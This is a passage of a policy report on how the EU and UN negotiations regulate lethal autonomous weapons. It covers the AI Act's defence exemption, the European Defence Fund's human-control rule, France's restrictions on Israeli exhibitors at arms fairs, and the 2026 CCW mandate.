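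The reasons are in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*). It cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. It also cites the treaty's separate chapter on defence policy, under which governments normally decide unanimously. Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European land forces, notes as a further reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in warfare and the use of lethal force. The EU thus leaves the question to international law, which France and Israel interpret differently.

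The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. Finabel notes that dual-use AI, which has both civilian and military uses, falls within the Act. A Mistral language model on the civilian market must therefore comply with the Act, but the Act does not govern how French officers use the model to summarise intelligence.

Policing is harder to separate from defence. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, reports that negotiators added the exemption near the end of their talks, and doubts that national security can easily be distinguished from public security in practice. Software that finds armed men in drone footage is exempt when the army uses it abroad. The Act should apply if the police use the same software to watch a demonstration, but it is less clear whether it applies when soldiers and police guard a railway station together.

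### What the European Defence Fund will not pay for

The European Defence Fund supports joint research and development by companies from several countries, with a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), excludes products that international law prohibits. Article 10(6) also bars funding for projects to develop lethal autonomous weapons that offer no "possibility for meaningful human control" when they select and attack human targets. Turek (2024), in *The European Defence Fund*, a report edited by the director of the campaign group Article 36, calls the regulation the first legally binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

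The exclusion is narrow. It applies only to weapons that lack the *possibility* of control, so a munition with an abort link could qualify for funding even if an army later chose not to use the link. The regulation does not define "meaningful" or specify whether a link that fails under jamming is good enough. The exclusion also covers only strikes against humans. A munition that attacks radars, such as the Harpy, could probably receive funding even if it had no operator, although its warhead may kill the radar's crew. A weapon that attacks tanks is harder to classify, because a tank normally has people inside.

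The Fund may still finance early warning systems and countermeasures "for defensive purposes". An anti-drone gun would hardly need this exception, since it shoots at machines. It probably matters more for air defences that can also fire at crewed aircraft.

Companies that apply for funding first write an ethics self-assessment. The European Commission screens it before signing the funding agreement, with help from independent experts, including specialists in defence ethics. A proposal that raises serious issues may get a fuller ethics assessment. The Commission can write conditions into the agreement, and it must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

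This procedure can stop a project whose design does not allow for an operator. It is much less effective for a weapon with several modes, because the armed forces choose the mode years after the Commission approves the funding. The regulation also leaves arms exports to the member states, so a government may sell the finished weapon to a country with looser rules.

The exclusion could become stricter, because the recitals in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* provide that eligibility should follow developments in international law. If a treaty binding the member states prohibited what France calls fully autonomous weapons, the Fund could no longer pay for their development, even for use against equipment.

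### Newer and larger funds

A December 2025 amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine and made it easier to move money into the Fund, but did not change the rule on autonomous weapons.

Most of the European Union's newer defence money is outside the Fund. The *EDIP Regulation* (2025) created a programme to secure the supply of defence products, worth €1.5 billion according to Heuking's *New EDIP Regulation 2025/2643* (2026). SAFE, a loan scheme for arms purchases, offers up to €150 billion, according to EUR-Lex's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE instrument)*. That is about sixteen times the Fund's budget. Article 10(6) restricts only "support from the Fund", so it does not by itself apply to SAFE loans or EDIP grants, which have their own eligibility rules.

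The rules on suppliers are a more immediate obstacle for Israeli companies. Under SAFE, the main contractors must have their seat and management in the EU, Ukraine or a few associated European countries, and a company controlled by another country needs special guarantees, according to Bird & Bird's *The SAFE Regulation*. The European Defence Fund has a similar rule. An Israeli manufacturer's German subsidiary could take part if Germany approved guarantees that, among other things, kept sensitive information from the parent company. These conditions protect European industry and secrets, and would apply equally to a company that doesn't make weapons. They don't apply when a government buys from Israel with money from its own budget.

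### What the European Parliament has asked for

The European Parliament wants to go further than the funding rule. The law firm CMS lists it among those calling for strict limits on lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. In a September 2018 resolution, the Parliament urged EU governments to work towards negotiations on a legally binding international ban.

Such resolutions are political statements. The EU legislates through regulations, directives and decisions. The governments decide EU defence policy, and the Parliament mainly has a right to be informed and consulted, so France would not break EU law by deploying a weapon that the Parliament had condemned. However, the Parliament has power over spending programmes, because it adopts laws such as the Defence Fund regulation jointly with the governments. A demand for "meaningful human control" could therefore become binding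 as a rule on EU spending, even though it did not bind national armies.

### What European countries buy from Israel

Israeli companies signed defense export contracts worth $19.2 billion in 2025, nearly 30% more than in 2024, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026). Europe was the largest market, with 36% of the total, but the value of its new contracts fell to about $6.9 billion. In 2024, European countries accounted for over half of the $14.8 billion total, or more than $7.4 billion, according to the ministry's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports* (2025).

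The ministry maintains that European demand is still high despite sanctions over the war in Gaza (Fabian, 2026, *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row*). One year's figures do not disprove this. Contracts of $100 million or more made up 53% of the 2025 total, so a single large order can change a region's share considerably.

Missile, rocket and air-defence systems were the biggest category of Israel's worldwide arms sales in 2025, at 29%, while drones made up 4%. Germany's expanded order for Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, contributed to the record defence exports, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports, Israel MOD Leads 15-Company Delegation to ILA Berlin* (2026). Grosswald's *Eurosatory Bars Israeli Offensive Systems, Permits Only Air and Missile Defence* notes that Finland has bought David's Sling, another Israeli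 air-defence system.

Loitering munitions and rifle sights, which raise the hardest questions about target selection, make up a smaller part of the trade, and the ministry gives no separate figures for them. Estonia ordered long-range loitering munitions from IAI in 2023. The British army bought SMASH rifle sights the same year, mainly to shoot down small drones.

### Do sales come with conditions on human control?

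Israel's defence ministry reported a "significant easing of export licensing policies" in 2025, together with stronger oversight to protect classified assets and defence secrets. Its account of the reform mentions no condition on how much control a buyer's soldiers must have over a weapon. This fits Israel's view that the law contains no such requirement, although an individual licence could still include one. A buyer may also have insisted on an abort function, but arms contracts are rarely public.

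The legal review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also applies when a state acquires a weapon, and every EU member state has joined the Protocol. Estonia, for example, must therefore review any Israeli munition it buys, even if Israel had no treaty duty to do so. A careful reviewer could limit approval to certain target types or areas, but those limits would apply only to that buyer, and other customers might set none.

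France also places conditions on licences for exports to Israel. In its September 2025 answer to a deputy's question, *Participation israélienne au salon du Bourget et respect du droit humanitaire* (Dufau, 2025), the foreign ministry wrote that France does not sell weapons to Israel and exports only items for defensive purposes, such as components for Iron Dome, and components that Israeli companies assemble and re-export. France wants to make sure that its components do not end up in systems used in Gaza. The conditions do not cover whether a person or a machine selects the targets.

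### Israeli companies at French arms fairs, 2024 to 2026

France's dispute with Israel over arms exhibitions began in May 2024, shortly before Eurosatory, a large land-warfare fair near Paris. The French defence ministry said that conditions were "no longer met" to host Israeli companies while President Macron was calling on Israel to stop its operations in Rafah, in southern Gaza. The ban affected 74 companies, according to Jewish Insider (2024). A commercial court overturned the ban, but by then the Israeli delegation had no plans to travel.

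For the naval fair Euronaval that autumn, the government tried a narrower rule that denied stands only to Israeli companies whose equipment was in use, or might be used, in Gaza or Lebanon. The Paris commercial court suspended this rule too, on 30 October 2024. According to *JUSTICE*, the judges found that it discriminated by nationality because France had set no such condition for American, German or French companies whose equipment was used in the same operations.

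The government later won, though press accounts often leave this out. In March 2025 the Tribunal des conflits, which settles disputes over which French courts may hear a case, held that the ban was inseparable from France's conduct of its foreign relations. Neither the ordinary nor the administrative courts could therefore review it, according to the Conseil d'État's *Jurisprudence du Tribunal des conflits* (2025). The tribunal did not decide whether the ban was discriminatory, so it did not refute the commercial court's finding, but that finding no longer had any legal effect.

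At the Paris Air Show in June 2025, organisers put black walls around the stands of IAI, Rafael and Elbit after Israel's defence ministry refused to let offensive weapons be removed. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Statement Regarding Israeli Participation in the Paris Air Show* (2025) states that a French court declined to intervene because it lacked the authority. The trade minister, Laurent Saint-Martin, told parliament that companies from all countries had faced conditions and that most Israeli ones had respected them, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Stand israélien au Salon du Bourget*.

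France appeared to drop its restrictions in November 2025 after the ceasefire in Gaza, Breaking Defense reported, but they returned the following summer. France barred Israeli officials and an Israeli national pavilion from Eurosatory 2026. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France restricts Israeli presence at Europe’s biggest defense show* that Israeli companies could show only products "exclusively intended for air, missile and ballistic-missile defense", and that the organiser confirmed the rule applied to no other country.

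On the opening day of Eurosatory, 15 June, the stands of Smart Shooter, the drone maker Aeronautics, the camera maker Controp and several others were behind temporary walls. The organisers said these displays broke the government's rules, according to Breaking Defense's *Israeli MoD cries foul as Israeli booths ‘boarded up’ at Eurosatory* (2026). The Israel Ministry of Defense (2026) replied that the companies had shown "solely defensive systems".

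Both statements may be accurate. A long-range camera is defensive when it is used to watch for missiles, but it is not exclusively for air defence if a customer can also point it at a village. Smart Shooter's sight presents the same problem, since a soldier can use it against a drone or a person.

According to IsraelValley's *Les israéliens sont choqués par les décisionnaires français* (2026), the air-defence rule applied again at Euronaval, which opened on 3 November 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *France restricts Israeli defense firms at Euronaval 2026* reported that Elbit had announced shortly before the fair that it would present underwater drones and unmanned boats, neither of which is an air-defence system.

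### A dispute about the war, not about autonomy

France's official reasons concern Israel's military operations. In 2024 the government cited operations in Rafah, then in Gaza and Lebanon. In June 2026 Nicolas Roche, the secretary-general for defence and national security, wrote that the restrictions reflected a policy seeking "peace and stability in Gaza, the West Bank and Lebanon", according to *Israel Slams Eurosatory Move to Close Israeli Defense Pavilions Overnight* (Benson, 2026). French officials did not mention autonomous weapons or targeting software in any of these explanations.

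The choice of permitted products also suggests that the exhibition rules were not meant to protect human control of weapons. France allowed companies to display air defences, which are among the most automated weapons that Israel sells, but closed the stand of a company whose rifle sight leaves the choice of target to a soldier. Some opponents of the war object to Israel's use of AI in Gaza, but the exhibition rules do not support that objection.

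Other European countries handled Israeli participation in trade fairs differently. Britain kept official Israeli delegations out of its DSEI fair in 2025 but let Israeli companies exhibit. A Dutch fair excluded Israeli companies that year. Germany hosted an Israeli national pavilion in Berlin five days before Eurosatory opened in 2026.

Israel sees the French restrictions as protectionism. The Israel Ministry of Defense (2026) called the Eurosatory decision disgraceful and said it "reeks of political and commercial calculation", accusing France of hiding Israeli systems that outperform French ones. In 2025 the ministry's director general, Amir Baram, had called the walls at the air show "absolutely, bluntly Antisemitic".

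France is unlikely to have had a purely commercial motive. It has an arms industry to protect and is still trying to catch up in loitering munitions, but it let Israeli companies show air defences, which France also makes and for which Israel has won large European orders. The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger, because the 2026 rule applied only to Israeli exhibitors.

In April 2026, before the latest restrictions, Israel's defence ministry suspended all procurement from France, citing an "ongoing pattern of French policies" that it said harmed the country's defence.

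## The negotiations at the United Nations

France could restrict Israeli exhibitors on its own, but it needs other countries' agreement to make rules on autonomous weapons for them. The number of governments that must agree depends on where they negotiate.

### One objection in Geneva, a majority in New York

The CCW has 128 member states and takes decisions by consensus. A proposal passes unless a member objects, so every member has a veto. A government that dislikes a text can still let it through by staying silent, or by accepting it and putting its own interpretation on record, as Turkey did with the GGE's report.

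The need for consensus applies at every stage. The mandate for 2024 to 2026 required the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems to formulate its elements "by consensus" (United Nations, 2025). While drafting, the group worked on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A state that had accepted the definition could therefore withdraw its agreement if it disliked a later paragraph on control.

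Even the rules of procedure need everyone's consent. At the preparatory committee in September 2026, Russia accepted them only on the understanding that non-governmental organisations would not make accusations against member states. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia would treat the decision as void if they did.

Article 8 of the convention may offer a way around the first veto. Any member can propose an additional protocol, and if a majority of at least 18 members agrees, the UN must convene a conference on it. Panama suggested exploring this route in September. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had also told governments that they would have a procedural option if they could not agree on a mandate. However, the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority could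 therefore probably convene a conference but might not be able to adopt a protocol there.

In the UN General Assembly, each of the 193 members has one vote and no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December. These resolutions do not bind states. According to Computer Weekly, only Security Council resolutions are binding.

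The Assembly can also start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An autonomous weapons treaty negotiated this way could be much stricter than anything the states in the CCW would accept, but Israel, Russia and the United States could stay out.

### How France and Israel voted

Austria has led the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. In the first, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and France and Israel wrote their 2024 submissions in response. The table lists the committee votes and the final votes separately.

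| Vote | For, against, abstaining | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, First Committee | 164, 5, 8 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2023, final | 152, 4, 11 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2024, First Committee | 161, 3, 13 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2024, final | 166, 3, 15 | In favour | Abstained |
| 2025, First Committee | 156, 5, 8 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| 2025, final | 164, 6, 7 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
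| 2026, First Committee | 163 for | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The United Nations press service named the states that opposed the 2023 draft in committee or abstained on it, and Human Rights Watch (2024) did the same for the final vote of 2024. France is on neither list. The table counts it as in favour, although a state that was absent would also be missing from the lists.

Israel abstained in 2024, and Russia voted against. China, India and Iran also abstained, as did Ukraine and five members of the European Union: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. All five are on NATO's eastern side, so worry about Russia may explain their votes better than any shared view of the law.

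Between the final votes of 2024 and 2025, votes against rose from three to six and abstentions fell from 15 to seven, so Israel's earlier abstentions are an unreliable guide to its later votes. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW to complete its elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The majority in New York was using its votes to advance the CCW talks in Geneva rather than replace them.

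The General Assembly votes separately on military AI in general and on AI in nuclear command. In 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on the nuclear question. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that the text asked nuclear-armed states to ensure that people keep ultimate control over the use of nuclear weapons. The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. France and Israel voted against it, along with Russia, Britain and the United States, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. France had already made a similar commitment with Britain and the United States in 2022, so it probably objected to the Assembly setting terms for nuclear forces rather than to the principle.

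### The voluntary declarations

Governments have also endorsed several political texts that create no legal duties. Three come from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

| Text | Main commitment | France | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Legal reviews, testing, training and a responsible human chain of command | Endorsed | Had not endorsed by April 2024 |
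| REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023 | Responsible use of military AI, with people accountable | Endorsed | Attended but did not sign |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over force | Endorsed | No known endorsement |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Human control of AI-enabled weapons | Launched it | No known endorsement |
| REAIM document, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility and clear chains of command | Endorsed | No known endorsement |

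France launched the Paris declaration at its AI summit, and the declaration's wording on control is close to France's national position. The American declaration instead refers to a chain of command and does not require human control of each weapon. Israel has endorsed neither. Its decision not to endorse the American text is harder to explain, because it could accept that text without changing its view of the law.

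Most of these texts apply to military AI in general, so their commitments on training and testing extend to software that only proposes targets, such as the Gospel. The Geneva talks do not cover such software. No one can enforce these commitments, and support for the REAIM texts has shrunk. About 60 states backed the first one, including the United States and China. In 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed, and the United States and China did not.

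### What the September report left out

The GGE met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, although France and the United States dated the agreement to early Saturday, 5 September, presumably because the meeting ran past midnight. The report recommended that the November conference endorse the agreed elements and decide, again by consensus, what the group should do next.

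The following week, governments told the preparatory committee what they had given up to reach consensus. According to the United Nations transcript, Brazil complained that the text omitted the requirements of reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier draft had contained. The text also no longer stated that weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit are prohibited. Ireland regretted the loss of the legal review of systems after modification and the paragraph on ethical perspectives.

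Paragraph 36(d) deals with changes to a mission, but Norway said the report left out a requirement for people to authorise material changes to mission and target parameters. This omission should matter a great deal to France, given the ban it proposes. The French delegate listed limits on such changes among the missing elements, along with legal reviews of modified systems, testing and the practical side of accountability.

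France said that the report confirmed the two-tier approach and contained "clear prohibitions". Cuba thought the two-tier approach had been lost, and Brazil said the language on prohibitions had been diluted. The ICRC, whose assessment was closer to Brazil's, welcomed the statement that accountability cannot be transferred to a machine, but said the report mostly restated general principles and lacked the operational guidance that developers and armed forces need.

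The United States was much happier. It praised the definition and the paragraphs on control, and said the group needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when states should review modified systems.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They wanted states to adopt it within a year, according to Kommersant's *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* (2026).

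Supporters of binding rules had a majority behind them, though its size depends on what one counts. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, put the number of countries that backed such rules at around 100. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. A government that is only open to a treaty may not fight for it when negotiations become difficult.

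The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to The Science Diplomat, had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia maintained that existing law governs these weapons and raised procedural objections. In September it had said that the GGE "should remain a forum for discussions".

The result was a two-year mandate for the GGE to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. States will decide on its legal form only after the drafting is finished.

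The new mandate requires the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to write the instrument itself, whereas the old one allowed it to formulate only "elements of an instrument". But the group still works by consensus, so a state that opposes a binding protocol can spend two years improving the text and then refuse to make it binding. Supporters of a treaty also have some leverage because they can refuse to endorse a weak framework, although blocking it would leave them with no instrument.

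Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" and said that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. One diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol was still possible.

The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. In September it had told governments that the GGE had finished its job and that the only sensible next step was to create the instrument. The GGE will now do that, so the ICRC's remaining objection concerns the legal force of the result. Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay to a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

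### Has France given up on a binding protocol?

In 2024 France asked for a treaty in the form of an additional protocol to the CCW. Its later statements were less demanding. In September 2025 it joined Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which 39 member states and three observers supported. Its supporters called the draft a sufficient basis for "negotiations of an instrument" within the CCW. They mentioned existing protocols as an example but did not ask for a new one or use the words "legally binding".

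That wording probably helped attract governments with different ambitions. In *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, the campaign group Article 36 counted 14 NATO members among the signatories. It also said that Russia, the United States or others might veto negotiations or insist on something other than a legal instrument, which is roughly what happened 14 months later.

France softened its position again in September 2026. On the first day of the preparatory committee, it asked for a new mandate "to discuss a future instrument". The next day it said this "could be a mandate for negotiations", but acknowledged that others might disagree and offered to help find a mandate that everyone could accept. Both quotations come from the interpreter. France had also written a paper with Belgium, Germany and Singapore setting out the options. Brazil and Ireland rejected outright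 the option of only extending the existing talks. In November France supported negotiations that left the legal status open.

This can reasonably be seen as a tactic. France still wants the two-tier approach, and the new mandate allows a protocol. A demand for binding rules in November would have met a veto, which might have left the GGE without a mandate. France also gains little from a treaty that its main military competitors ignore, since it would restrict French weapons, such as those planned for Pendragon, but not theirs.

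France's choice of allies suggests the opposite. Belgium helped write the options paper and still joined the seven states demanding a protocol. France could also have joined them and accepted a compromise on the last night. Instead, it offered flexibility two months before the conference, when the United States and Russia had conceded nothing on the legal form.

France seems to have kept the aim but given it lower priority. It appears to care more about keeping the major military powers in the talks than about the legal form of the outcome. The decision in 2028 will be a better test, because France will then have to choose between a binding protocol that some powers reject and a non-binding framework.

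### Why Israel defends the CCW

At the preparatory committee in September 2026, Israel repeated its support for the CCW, calling the GGE's report the latest example of why the CCW is the most appropriate forum. It also stressed that the report did not prejudge the nature of any future outcome. Israel said it was ready to continue the "constructive discussion" under whatever mandate the members chose, but did not mention negotiations.

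In November, Israel opposed adopting binding rules quickly, according to The Jerusalem Post. Kommersant listed it among the states that considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive. Neither report quotes an Israeli delegate, so the September statement is the better guide to Israel's reasoning. Israel did not block the two-year mandate, even though that mandate could lead to a protocol.

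The UN General Assembly in New York is the rival forum to the CCW. In 2024 it ordered consultations there open to all states, including those outside the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* reported. Israel took part when they opened in May 2025, according to the speakers' list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

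A treaty on autonomous weapons could affect Israel even if Israel did not sign it. Israel has not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which other governments negotiated outside the CCW after talks there had disappointed them. If European states joined a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, their armies could no longer buy Israeli munitions that broke its rules. Widely accepted treaty rules can also become customary law over time, which can bind states outside the treaty. Israel can block a treaty in Geneva, where the CCW decides by consensus, but it has only one of 193 votes in the General Assembly in New York.

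A state can defend the CCW and still want a treaty. South Africa wanted a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Singapore argued that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed outside it. This is a serious argument for staying in the CCW, and France seems to share it. The argument is weaker if those states keep refusing to make binding rules there. Sri Lanka told the committee that consensus "should not be an obstacle" to progress.

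Three other European governments show how far one can support the CCW and still disagree about its purpose:

- **Germany** has stayed close to France. It joined the 2025 statement and the options paper, and in September 2026 it spoke of a "meaningful instrument" without demanding that it be binding.
- **The United Kingdom** did not join the 2025 statement. Four months earlier it had helped to lead another one, which called the CCW the best chance of progress. Article 36 believes the purpose was to prevent states from discussing the subject in New York. In 2026 Britain asked for a mandate with "broad support".
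- **Austria** has used both forums. It sponsors the Assembly's resolutions and was one of the seven states that demanded a protocol in November. It had warned in September that another mandate just to deliberate would not settle anything.
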